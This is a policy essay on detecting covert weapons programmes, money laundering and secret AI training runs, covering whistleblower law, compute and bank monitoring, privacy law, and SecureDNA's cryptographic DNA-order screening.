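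In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information. Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by secretly importing and using uranium. The unfinished plant did not break the agreement, because the older rule on design information still applied to Iran and did not yet require it to declare the plant.

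Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and US officials later said it had been a nearly finished reactor. The IAEA received intelligence about the building only after the attack. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors visited in June 2008, but they still found particles of processed uranium. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. If Israel and the United States had shared their intelligence earlier, inspectors could have asked to see the building intact, though Syria might have refused.

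States sometimes disclose covert nuclear work before inspectors find it. South Korea did so in 2004 while ratifying the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA had introduced after its failure in Iraq. South Korea disclosed undeclared enrichment experiments from as recently as 2000 and other undeclared work dating back to 1979. Roberts suggests that the Protocol's wider declaration requirements prompted the disclosure.

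### A cult, a mail order, poisoned letters and a warehouse

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, began trying to make biological and chemical weapons in about 1990. In 1993 people living near its Tokyo building complained of a foul smell. The cult refused to let health officials inside, and investigators established only years later that it had been trying to spread anthrax. In June 1994 it killed seven people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto. Police suspected a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, whose wife was in a coma from the gas. They later found chemical traces near the cult's compound, and were preparing to raid it when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. That attack killed 13 people and injured another 5,500, according to Alexanian and Langenkamp, in *Is That DNA Dangerous?*

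A few weeks later, police in Ohio searched the home of Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and former member of a white supremacist group. Harris had ordered plague bacteria by post. As Alexanian and Langenkamp recount, he kept telephoning the supply company to ask when they would arrive, and a worried employee called the Centers for Disease Control. Police found the vials in his car. The purchase was legal, so the supplier had no rule to apply, and Harris's only crime was falsely claiming to work with the CIA. Congress later restricted the sale of dangerous microbes.

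Anthrax sent through the US post killed five people in the autumn of 2001. A doctor in Florida recognised the disease in the first victim about two weeks after the first letters went out. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked with anthrax as part of his job and did not need a supplier.

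In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. She found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. Prosecutors charged its operator over the sale of medical test kits, not over any planned attack. No federal agency routinely inspects private laboratories that use neither public money nor regulated pathogens, so a weapons laboratory could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

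### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from customers outside Estonia passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch, and much of it was suspicious. In 2007, Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch and Russia's central bank warned about the branch's customers, but managers in Copenhagen accepted the branch's assurances.

In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading unit in the Baltic states, reported the problem internally. He had looked up one customer in the British company register and found that it had declared itself dormant, although it was moving large sums through the branch. The bank's auditors confirmed many of his concerns within months, but the bank took about two years to close the accounts. The public learned the scale of the affair only after newspapers investigated.

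| Case | First suspicion | Could the official system have seen it? | Time hidden (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | US intelligence | Inspectors saw only declared buildings | 10 years |
| North Korea | IAEA measurements | Yes, once inspections began | Several years, then months |
| Iran | Opposition group | Natanz did not yet have to be declared | 17 years of enrichment work |
| Syria | Foreign intelligence | Inspectors had no access to the site | 6 years |
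| Aum Shinrikyo | Neighbours' complaints | Yes, but officials did not get inside | 5 years |
| Harris | Supplier's employee | No rule forbade the order | Weeks |
| Anthrax letters | A patient's illness | The suspect had authorised access | 2 weeks; suspect, 7 years |
| Reedley | City code officer | No agency was looking | Months |
| Danske Bank | Regulators, then an employee | Yes | 6 years until the employee's report |

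### Noticing is only the start

Official checks raised the first suspicion in just two of these cases, North Korea and Danske Bank. In three others, a neighbour, a supplier's employee and a city officer noticed something odd that no rule required them to look for. The supplier's employee, for example, noticed Harris's impatience on the telephone, which software that screens orders would not have detected.

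The cases also suggest that suspicions achieve little unless someone follows them up. Health officials stood outside Aum's building almost two years before the subway attack, and Danske had warnings for six years before Wilkinson wrote to his managers. By contrast, inspectors visited Natanz just over six months after the opposition group's announcement and could establish what was there. A tip is much more useful to an official who has the right to enter a building or demand records.

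Fraud statistics also suggest that insiders are valuable. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also reflects a law that pays informants a share of the money, and it does not account for fraud that nobody reported.

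Known cases can suggest which detection methods work better than others, but not how well any of them works, because they exclude programmes that were never discovered. If tips exposed 40% of covert programmes and inspections exposed another 10%, tips would account for four fifths of known cases. The share would be the same if the rates were 4% and 1%, even though 95% of programmes would then remain undiscovered.

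Even that comparison is uncertain. Intelligence services keep many of their successes secret, and the press doesn't report it when a DNA supplier quietly refuses an order. A government that decides against building a bomb because it fears inspectors leaves no record, so inspections may deter far more programmes than they expose.

### Wrong, frightened or absent informants

Informants can be mistaken or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his claim to help justify its 2003 invasion, but he later admitted he had made it up. In the anthrax investigation, the FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist, after people who knew him named him as a possible suspect. The government eventually cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

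Secret intelligence is also hard to use as evidence, even when it is right. In 2011 governments gave the IAEA documents about Iran's work on weapons but withheld their sources. According to Roberts, Iran dismissed the matter as "100 percent political", and this delayed international action.

Honest insiders often stay silent because they have a lot to lose. Wilkinson left Danske under a confidentiality agreement, and newspapers later named him against his wishes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help.

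None of this helps against a lone offender who confides in nobody. Such a person may still alarm a supplier, as Harris did, or a colleague. Psychiatrists who reviewed Ivins's records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from the clearance he needed. But other people have nothing to report if someone has lawful access and shows no obvious warning signs.

### Legal protection for AI insiders

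A potential AI whistleblower may also lack legal protection, because most US state laws protect only employees who report a breach of the law, and training a powerful model in secret may not be illegal. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as an exception to this limit on state protections.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some employees who report a danger when their company has broken no law. The danger has to be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal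 conduct. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting violations of the EU's AI Act.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar for protection than SB 53. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as breaches of federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues find in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026) that the bill already meets most standards of good practice. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that such a danger or breach existed, and could report it to a manager, a regulator or Congress. To win a retaliation claim, the employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's action.

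Gitau and colleagues also find weaknesses in the bill. It covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also does not clearly protect outside testers of a developer's models, because the developer does not employ them. The same gap would probably affect a cloud company's technician who noticed that a customer was training an undeclared model. A similar gap in a US law on shareholder fraud contributed to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it.

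The bill would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not ban companies from writing them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such agreements deter employees who do not know a court would reject them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can already punish a company merely for imposing one, and it won an $18 million penalty in one case. Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to state explicitly that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

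Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Other proposals offer less protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate advanced models, would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. But as introduced in July 2026, it would not protect the job of an employee who reported one, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

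The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would reward people who report illegal chip exports, which could help to find the chips for a covert training run. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of any penalty, according to Lawfare. The bill copies an SEC programme that has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. Large rewards may also attract false claims, but customs papers and serial numbers make a claim about chips easier to check than one about someone's intentions.

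### How many people would have to keep the secret?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check that states are keeping an agreement on AI. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared and compare it with what they knew. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to stop employees from reporting.

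These methods need no new technology, and they could also expose someone who tampers with monitoring equipment. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable the methods are, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. They also note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would probably need their help too.

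If each of *n* people who know about a violation has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited on three earlier models. The table shows this chance for those counts and for a hypothetical team of 30.

| People who know | Chance of a report if *p* = 1% | Chance of a report if *p* = 0.1% |
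|---|---|---|
| 30 (hypothetical) | 26% | 3% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 94% | 25% |
| 529 (Llama 3) | over 99% | 41% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | over 99% | 71% |

A covert run could need fewer people than these counts suggest, because developers credit people generously and by different rules. Many contributors might also not realise that the run broke an agreement. On the other hand, the lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres, and the GPT-4 list excludes Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI used. It is also optimistic to assume that each person's chance of talking is independent, since a government that vets and watches its staff could make all of them less likely to talk.

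Automated AI research will probably reduce the number of people a covert programme needs. AI models have become much better at software engineering and research since Baker and colleagues wrote, and the drop from 287 people to 30 in the table would remove most of the protection. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be needed, including an organisation's leaders, its data centre maintenance staff and those who oversee its AI systems. A maintenance worker may know that a building is full of AI chips but not that its owner has hidden it from inspectors, which is a good reason to let staff see what their employer has declared.

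Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan US draft bill that would let the government's AI testing centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in the development of frontier models. This oversight is meant to keep people in control of increasingly automated research, but developers that complied would also have to employ people who understood what their AI systems were doing and could report it. A company or state willing to hide a whole training run might ignore the requirement.

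## What do these systems cost in privacy, and what happens to people wrongly flagged?

Routine screening, unlike a whistleblower's report about a particular person, examines everyone who orders DNA or holds a bank account. Nearly all of them are innocent, and how much screening harms them depends on how much the checkers see and keep, and on whether someone wrongly suspected can clear up the mistake. The last column of the table describes a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024. It would have made American cloud companies report certain foreign customers who train large AI models. President Trump revoked the order behind this part of the rule a year later.

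| Question | DNA orders | Nuclear sites | Bank accounts | Cloud customers (2024 US proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many innocent parties do the checkers observe? | All customers of suppliers that screen | Fewer than 200 states | Nearly every adult in a rich country | Foreign customers, with reports on those training certain large models |
| What do they see? | The sequence, the buyer's identity and often the purpose | Stocks of material, plant designs, dust samples | Identity and every payment through the account | Name, contact details, IP addresses, source of payment, existence of the training run |
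| Who sees it? | The supplier and its screening service; the FBI if they flag an order | IAEA staff | The bank; if it files a report, 464 US agencies can search for it | The provider; the Department of Commerce if the provider reports the customer |
| How long do they keep it? | At least 8 years | At least 5 years in the plant's own accounts | 5 years at a US bank; at least 10 in FinCEN's database | No agreed period |
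| What else could they use it for? | Copying unpublished research | Espionage, military targeting | Tax, drug and sanctions cases | Commercial espionage, export control cases |
| Does a flagged party find out, and can it answer? | Usually learns of a delay or refusal and can send more evidence | Yes, before the IAEA's board | Never learns of the report; may learn of a closure | Not settled |

Bargaining power explains some of these differences. States negotiate their safeguards agreements and have secured the right to reject individual inspectors and to answer an accusation. Bank customers have to accept the law and the bank's terms, and they have the least chance to answer an accusation.

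### Reports the customer never sees

US banks may not tell a customer about a suspicious activity report or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. FinCEN and four bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA and OCC) explain why in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports. But the rule also applies to innocent customers, so someone who could explain a payment with a single invoice may never learn that it raised suspicion.

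Banks can tell customers more than many banks had assumed. According to the joint statement, a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction, ask where the money came from, and tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could then guess that a report exists.

The statement permits these explanations but does not require them. *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues that regulators should make them compulsory. If the rule let banks stay silent only about closures that followed a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that they had been reported. Banks could avoid this by always giving the underlying facts, which are not secret.

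Once a bank has filed a report, federal, state and local investigators can search for it without a judge's approval. In 1978 Congress gave customers a right to notice of many federal requests for their bank records, but exempted suspicious activity reports. The Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened the secrecy of reports and banks' protection from lawsuits over them. Judge and Kashyap think this favoured enforcement at the expense of transparency and privacy. An innocent person has no practical way to correct a report, because they would first have to know it exists.

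Money-laundering laws can also affect people they weren't meant to target. Judge and Kashyap cite research by Tino Cuéllar, then a law professor, showing that prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to substantially longer sentences for the defendants.

### Closed accounts

An account closure can do more immediate harm than a report, because wages and rent usually pass through the account. Some of the best figures come from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Its *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that firms ended 45,091 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, a tenfold increase to about 1,240 a day.

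The data do not show how many of these customers were innocent. If one in ten exits in 2024/25 was a mistake, firms wrongly dropped about 45,000 customers that year, but the true share could be much higher or lower. The FCA does not routinely count account closures of all kinds, so it is also hard to say what share of them are due to financial crime concerns.

The FCA looked at closures more broadly in 2023. According to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*, firms in the middle of the range had closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts. Most closures and refusals involved financial crime or unused accounts, and closing an unused account does little harm. The FCA was more worried about basic accounts, which exist for people who can't get an ordinary one. Firms in the middle of the range had declined up to 35.7% of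 applications for these in a year, and some of those applicants may have had no other way to get an account.

Few customers take a closure to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. It received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023-24, up from 2,683 the year before, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. Firms ended about 408,000 customer relationships over financial crime that year, more than a hundred for every complaint. The low complaint rate doesn't show that the other closures were justified, because customers who don't know why their account was closed can't easily tell whether the decision is worth contesting.

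Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones. This is called de-risking, and it can make financial sense even if nobody in the group has done anything wrong. As a made-up example, suppose an account earns the bank $150 a year, an alert costs $50 to investigate, and customers in one cash-based trade each set off four alerts a year. The bank loses $50 a year on each of these customers, so it is cheaper to close all their accounts than to find out who is honest.

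Judge and Kashyap see a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and keeping people in the banking system. De-risking may not help catch launderers, because as banks look more closely at transactions, dirty money may move to money-transfer firms, which the US tax service supervises much less effectively.

### What governments have done about closures since 2025

The US government has focused on account closures for political reasons. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to act against "debanking", which means refusing customers service because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business. Final rules published in April and June 2026 forbid three regulators from pressing banks to drop customers on those grounds, but don't restrict the banks themselves.

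The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also reviewed the nine largest. It concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine had policies that may have led them to deny or limit service on such grounds (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The policies restricted sectors such as coal, oil and firearms, often because of the risk to the bank's reputation. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination.

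That claim is stronger than a finding that policies *may* have led to refusals. The OCC (2025) published preliminary findings the previous December. According to Banking Dive, the law professor Adam Levitin objected that the agency had found closer scrutiny of some businesses but no denial of service. The review mainly concerned reputational risk, so it provides little evidence about customers who lost an account after a mistaken money-laundering alert.

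Closures have continued under the new policy. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 US consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts believed banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies. If so, these customers lost their accounts because government policy changed, not because their banks learned anything new about them.

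Britain now requires 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when a bank closes an account opened since 28 April 2026. Banks can act faster if they reasonably suspect serious crime, so the rule gives less protection to people flagged by mistake than to other customers.

In the European Union, legal residents have a right to a basic bank account, unless opening one would break the money-laundering rules. From July 2027, common EU rules will also require a person to review any automated decision to refuse or drop a customer, and will give the customer the right to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. That right does not extend to suspicious activity reports.

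### Laboratories and their trade secrets

A DNA order can reveal what a company is working on before it has published or patented anything. The supplier has to know the sequence to make it, so screening adds little to what the supplier sees. But screening can also involve an outside screening service and the FBI. The US policy of November 2026 sets an eight-year minimum for keeping records, which is longer than many start-ups last. Anyone who broke into a large supplier's archive could learn a lot about its customers' research.

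NIST will also set the timelines for reporting flagged orders, according to NTI. If NIST requires screening services to report immediately, the FBI could receive an innocent researcher's name before anyone at the supplier has looked at the order.

Having a DNA order refused is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because the customer can send a permit or try again. Doing so is harder for a small laboratory without a biosafety officer to vouch for it. Large universities have such officers, and Kevin Esvelt expects the new policy to give them a lot of extra work, according to 王.

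If American rules spread through the market, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects, laboratories abroad may have to meet standards they had no say in. Many also order through resellers. Under the earlier US framework, according to the center's summary, suppliers had to ask whether a customer would pass a sequence of concern to someone else, and assess that person too. A laboratory at the end of such a chain has more parties to convince and may never speak to the one that refuses it.

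### What a state gives up

Nuclear safeguards reveal little about private lives, but a government must let foreign officials into some of its most sensitive sites. The standard agreement therefore requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and ask for no more information than it needs.

Governments have some reason to worry that what inspectors learn will be used for other purposes. In 1999 US officials told newspapers that American intelligence had used a separate United Nations inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Details of a plant's design could also help a competitor copy it, and an air force could use its exact location and layout to plan an attack.

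A state under suspicion at least knows the accusation, and it can let inspectors visit and reply before the IAEA's board. But this did not protect Iraq in 2003. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had largely corrected the false alarm, but the United States and its allies did not accept the correction and invaded less than two weeks later.

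### Why American law allows bank monitoring

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. Bank records receive much less protection because of two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to keep records, partly because the government would still need legal process, such as a subpoena, to obtain them. It also upheld the duty to report large cash transactions for banks, but did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to make a transaction large enough to report. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but warned that a significant extension of reporting would raise difficult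 constitutional questions, because payments can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents suspected a man of running an illegal whiskey still, and his banks gave them copies of his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. The Supreme Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in these records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, the government can usually obtain a person's bank records without a warrant.

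Judge and Kashyap note that these decisions still support the system, even though it has grown and technology now makes people's payments far more revealing. The Court decided both cases before the law required suspicious activity reports.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the Court held that they generally needed one. It reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, which records its owner's movements automatically, so they do not really choose to share this information. Much of this reasoning could also apply to bank accounts, but the majority stated that it was not overturning *Miller*, and bank monitoring has continued.

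### Europe's ruling on ownership registers

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, people keep their right to privacy when they give information to a company or a register. Courts assess whether an intrusion on that right is necessary and proportionate.

The EU Court of Justice applied this test in November 2022, in a case against Luxembourg's register of beneficial owners. An EU directive had opened such registers to the public. The Court struck down that provision because anyone could use the registers to profile an owner's wealth and investments, then copy and spread the information. It accepted fighting money laundering as a legitimate aim, but found public access neither strictly necessary nor proportionate.

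After the decision, governments could still collect the information and investigators could still use it. The Court recognised that journalists and civil society groups may have a legitimate interest in access, and 2024 EU legislation provides for it. But several countries closed their registers to the public soon after the ruling, which made it harder for outsiders to find hidden owners. By the same reasoning, a confidential register of large AI training runs would be easier to defend in Europe than a public one.

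### Would a monitoring order make a cloud provider a government agent?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a cloud provider can examine data that the police would need a warrant to see. The provider loses this freedom if it searches as an agent of the government. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, asks when a duty to report on AI customers would make a provider such an agent.

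Appeal courts use different tests to decide whether a company that searches its users' files is acting as a government agent. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own interests. Others also treat a company as an agent if the government compelled the search. Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name, an appeal court therefore held that Google was not an agent when it chose to scan users' files.

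Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason. Providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if they knew about it, and would not have had to search for such runs. That makes the proposal easier to defend in court but less effective, because a provider could avoid reporting by choosing not to look.

A rule that ordered providers to inspect training data or models would be much more vulnerable. Providers could reply that they want to enforce their own terms, which already forbid harmful uses. Lu doubts this would be enough, because the leading providers monitor usage for performance and security but give no public sign of examining what customers train. If they began to do so only after a new law, they would struggle to argue that they were acting for business reasons.

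Even if a provider is a government agent, the Fourth Amendment applies only if the provider carries out a search, which generally means intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the 1976 decision, customers have no such expectation in their bank records, so a legal duty to monitor does not by itself make banks' work unconstitutional. Lu expects courts to treat cloud usage records similarly, because providers keep them for ordinary business purposes. An order to report how much compute a customer bought would therefore probably not violate the Fourth Amendment, whether or not the provider counted as an agent.

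The contents of a customer's files are different, especially if the customer encrypted them. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from trying to read a document. Lu's argument seems stronger for modern encryption, because nobody can learn or guess the key the way they could learn a language. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service. In their terms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all say that customers control their own data, and none says it will monitor that data for the police.

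If a private company has already searched a file, the government may repeat that search but not go beyond it. In cases about abuse images, appeal courts have split two to two on whether officials go beyond it when they open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. The same question would arise if software flagged a training run and an official examined the underlying data. A cautious provider would have an employee review each alert first, but then more people would see the customer's data.

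Lu also sees limits under the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. The government can probably require a provider to disclose facts such as the date and size of a training run. Its legal case would be weaker if it required an opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously, or made the provider write software to break its own encryption.

These protections matter most to Americans. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered foreign customers, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from a search by US agents. An inspection regime for American customers would face a stronger challenge than Commerce's proposal would.

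### How common is the checked act?

Few people ever encounter DNA screening, but banks see almost the whole population's payments, including those to doctors, churches and political parties. Each bank watches only its own customers, but it does so whether or not it suspects them of anything. Supporters of chokepoint checks often present them as an alternative to mass surveillance, which describes DNA screening fairly but bank monitoring poorly.

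The number of people wrongly flagged also grows with the number checked. Suppose a check wrongly flags one innocent customer in 1,000 each year. It would flag 200,000 innocent people a year if it covered 200 million, 10 a year if it covered 10,000, and about one every 20 years if it covered only the 50 largest customers of cloud companies. The error rate and populations are invented, but a check on cloud computing could be close to any of these three scales. An identity check on every account would be close to the scale of banking, while a check only on customers with enough compute for a frontier training run would affect very few.

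A narrow check can also become a broad one without any change in the law. The US threshold for reporting cash transactions has been $10,000 since 1972, so inflation has brought in more and more ordinary ones. The reach of a fixed compute threshold could grow much faster. If the price of compute halved every two years, a training run at the threshold that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford.

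## Can an order, a payment or a computation be checked without being seen?

A check at a chokepoint usually requires someone to read the data of everyone who passes through it. Cryptography can reduce how much they read. Some methods let two parties find out whether they hold the same item without showing each other anything else. SecureDNA already screens DNA orders this way. Banks have run trials with payment data, and a researcher has proposed a related system for AI data centres.

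### Comparing a DNA order with a secret list

SecureDNA hides the DNA order from the screening service and the hazard list from the supplier. The supplier still sees the order, because it has to read the sequence to make it.

The supplier's software first cuts the order into overlapping *windows*. A gene of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30 letters, starting with letters 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, and so on. The software also uses windows of 42 and 60 letters. It translates each 60-letter window into the 20 protein building blocks it encodes, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

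The supplier could then send the service a *hash* of each window, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to calculate the data from the hash. But the service could identify a window by hashing every possible one until it found a match, because there are only about 10¹⁸ windows of 30 letters. A modern Bitcoin-mining machine calculates more than 100 trillion hashes a second, and equipment that fast would get through all the windows in about three hours. The service would usually need far fewer guesses, because most ordered sequences come from organisms whose genomes are public.

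SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key to the calculation, so that nobody without the key can test a guess. The supplier must not have the key, or it could search for entries on the hazard list. The computers that hold the key, called key servers, must not be able to read the order. SecureDNA meets both conditions through *blinding*, in which the supplier disguises each hash before sending it to the key servers, then removes the disguise from their reply.

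Small numbers show how this works. Suppose that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, that the hash of a window is 3, and that the secret key is 4. The keyed hash is 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. The supplier can obtain this 12 without learning the key:

1. The supplier picks a random number, say 2, and raises its hash to that power. It sends the result, 3² = 9, to the key server.
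2. The key server raises 9 to the power of the key. 9⁴ is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 6, and the server sends back the 6.
3. The supplier undoes its own squaring by raising 6 to the sixth power. 6⁶ is 46,656, which leaves a remainder of 12.

Taking the sixth power undoes the squaring because the two steps together give the twelfth power. In this arithmetic, the eleventh power of each of these numbers is 1, so the twelfth power is the number itself. The key server receives only the 9, which could have come from any window because the supplier chose its power at random. The real system uses numbers so large that the supplier cannot work out the key from the replies.

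SecureDNA also splits the key among several servers, so a thief who broke into one would not obtain it. In a simple example with two servers, the key is 4, and a straight line starts at 4 and rises by 3 at each step. The first server's share is 7 and the second's is 10. Together the two shares determine the line, and so the key, but either share alone is compatible with any key. Each server applies its share to the blinded number, and the supplier combines the replies into the result that the whole key would have given.

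Finally, the supplier sends the keyed hashes to a database server, which holds the hazard list in the same keyed form and reports any matches.

| Party | What it handles | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The readable order | Whether the order matches a hazard, and at present which one |
| Key server | Blinded numbers | How many windows a supplier checks, and when |
| Database server | Keyed hashes of the order and the list | Which hazards the order matches, but not the rest of the sequence |
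| Curator of the list | The readable hazard list | Nothing about orders |

A laboratory reveals more when it orders hazardous DNA under a biosafety officer's certificate. The database server receives the certificate and notifies the officer, the lead scientist and the institution's legal contact. The customer must also confirm their identity with a one-time code or a physical security key that costs $20 to $30.

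SecureDNA's cryptography adds little to the cost of screening. Philanthropists have paid for the system, and its prototype ran on ordinary rented servers. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, screened more than 100 base pairs a second on each processor core, so one core could screen a gene of 1,000 base pairs in less than ten seconds. That is fast enough for a benchtop synthesizer to screen its own jobs.

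### What an independent security analysis found

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines how SecureDNA manages its keys and certificates, how its computers identify each other, and how it limits the number of queries. The researchers examined about 64,000 lines of its code. The documentation left out so much that they first had to work out from the code what the computers send each other. They then used a tool that searches every essentially different way an exchange can run when an attacker controls the network.

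The team found two structural weaknesses but did not break the cryptography. It judged the risk from the first to be low and from the second relatively low. The first was in a procedure meant to let suppliers and the server confirm each other's identity. Suppliers could confirm that the server was genuine, but the server could not be sure which supplier it was dealing with. This weakened the query limits, which help keep the hazard list secret, but only if an attacker had already compromised another part of the system. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the procedure by changing about five lines of code, and the team proved that the fixed procedure meets its goal.

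The second weakness was that the software did not firmly tie the database server's answers to the supplier's questions. Nobody could exploit this in the current software, but a later change to the settings might have made it exploitable. Version 1.1.0 includes an optional mode that could solve the problem, though Sherman and colleagues did not study that mode. The mode's main purpose is to give the supplier a signed record that it screened an order. An auditor could use such records to confirm that a supplier screens its orders.

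SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that they rely mainly on monitoring to detect abuse of the system. They also considered keeping the list secret less important than keeping orders secret, because most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues replied that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, and that a much simpler design would work if the list did not have to be secret. The second reply is strong, because suppliers who held the list could screen every order on their own computers.

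The analysis did not cover the monitoring, whose code is not public, or the biology behind the list. Suppliers also have to trust the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the key and issues the system's root certificates. Splitting the key protects against a compromised server, but not against misconduct by the foundation.

### Finding orders divided among suppliers

Keyed hashes could also help detect an order that a customer has split among several suppliers. If all suppliers use the same key, a given window produces the same hash no matter who submits it. A clearing house could then collect the hashes and, without reading the sequences, notice when several orders together cover much of one hazard.

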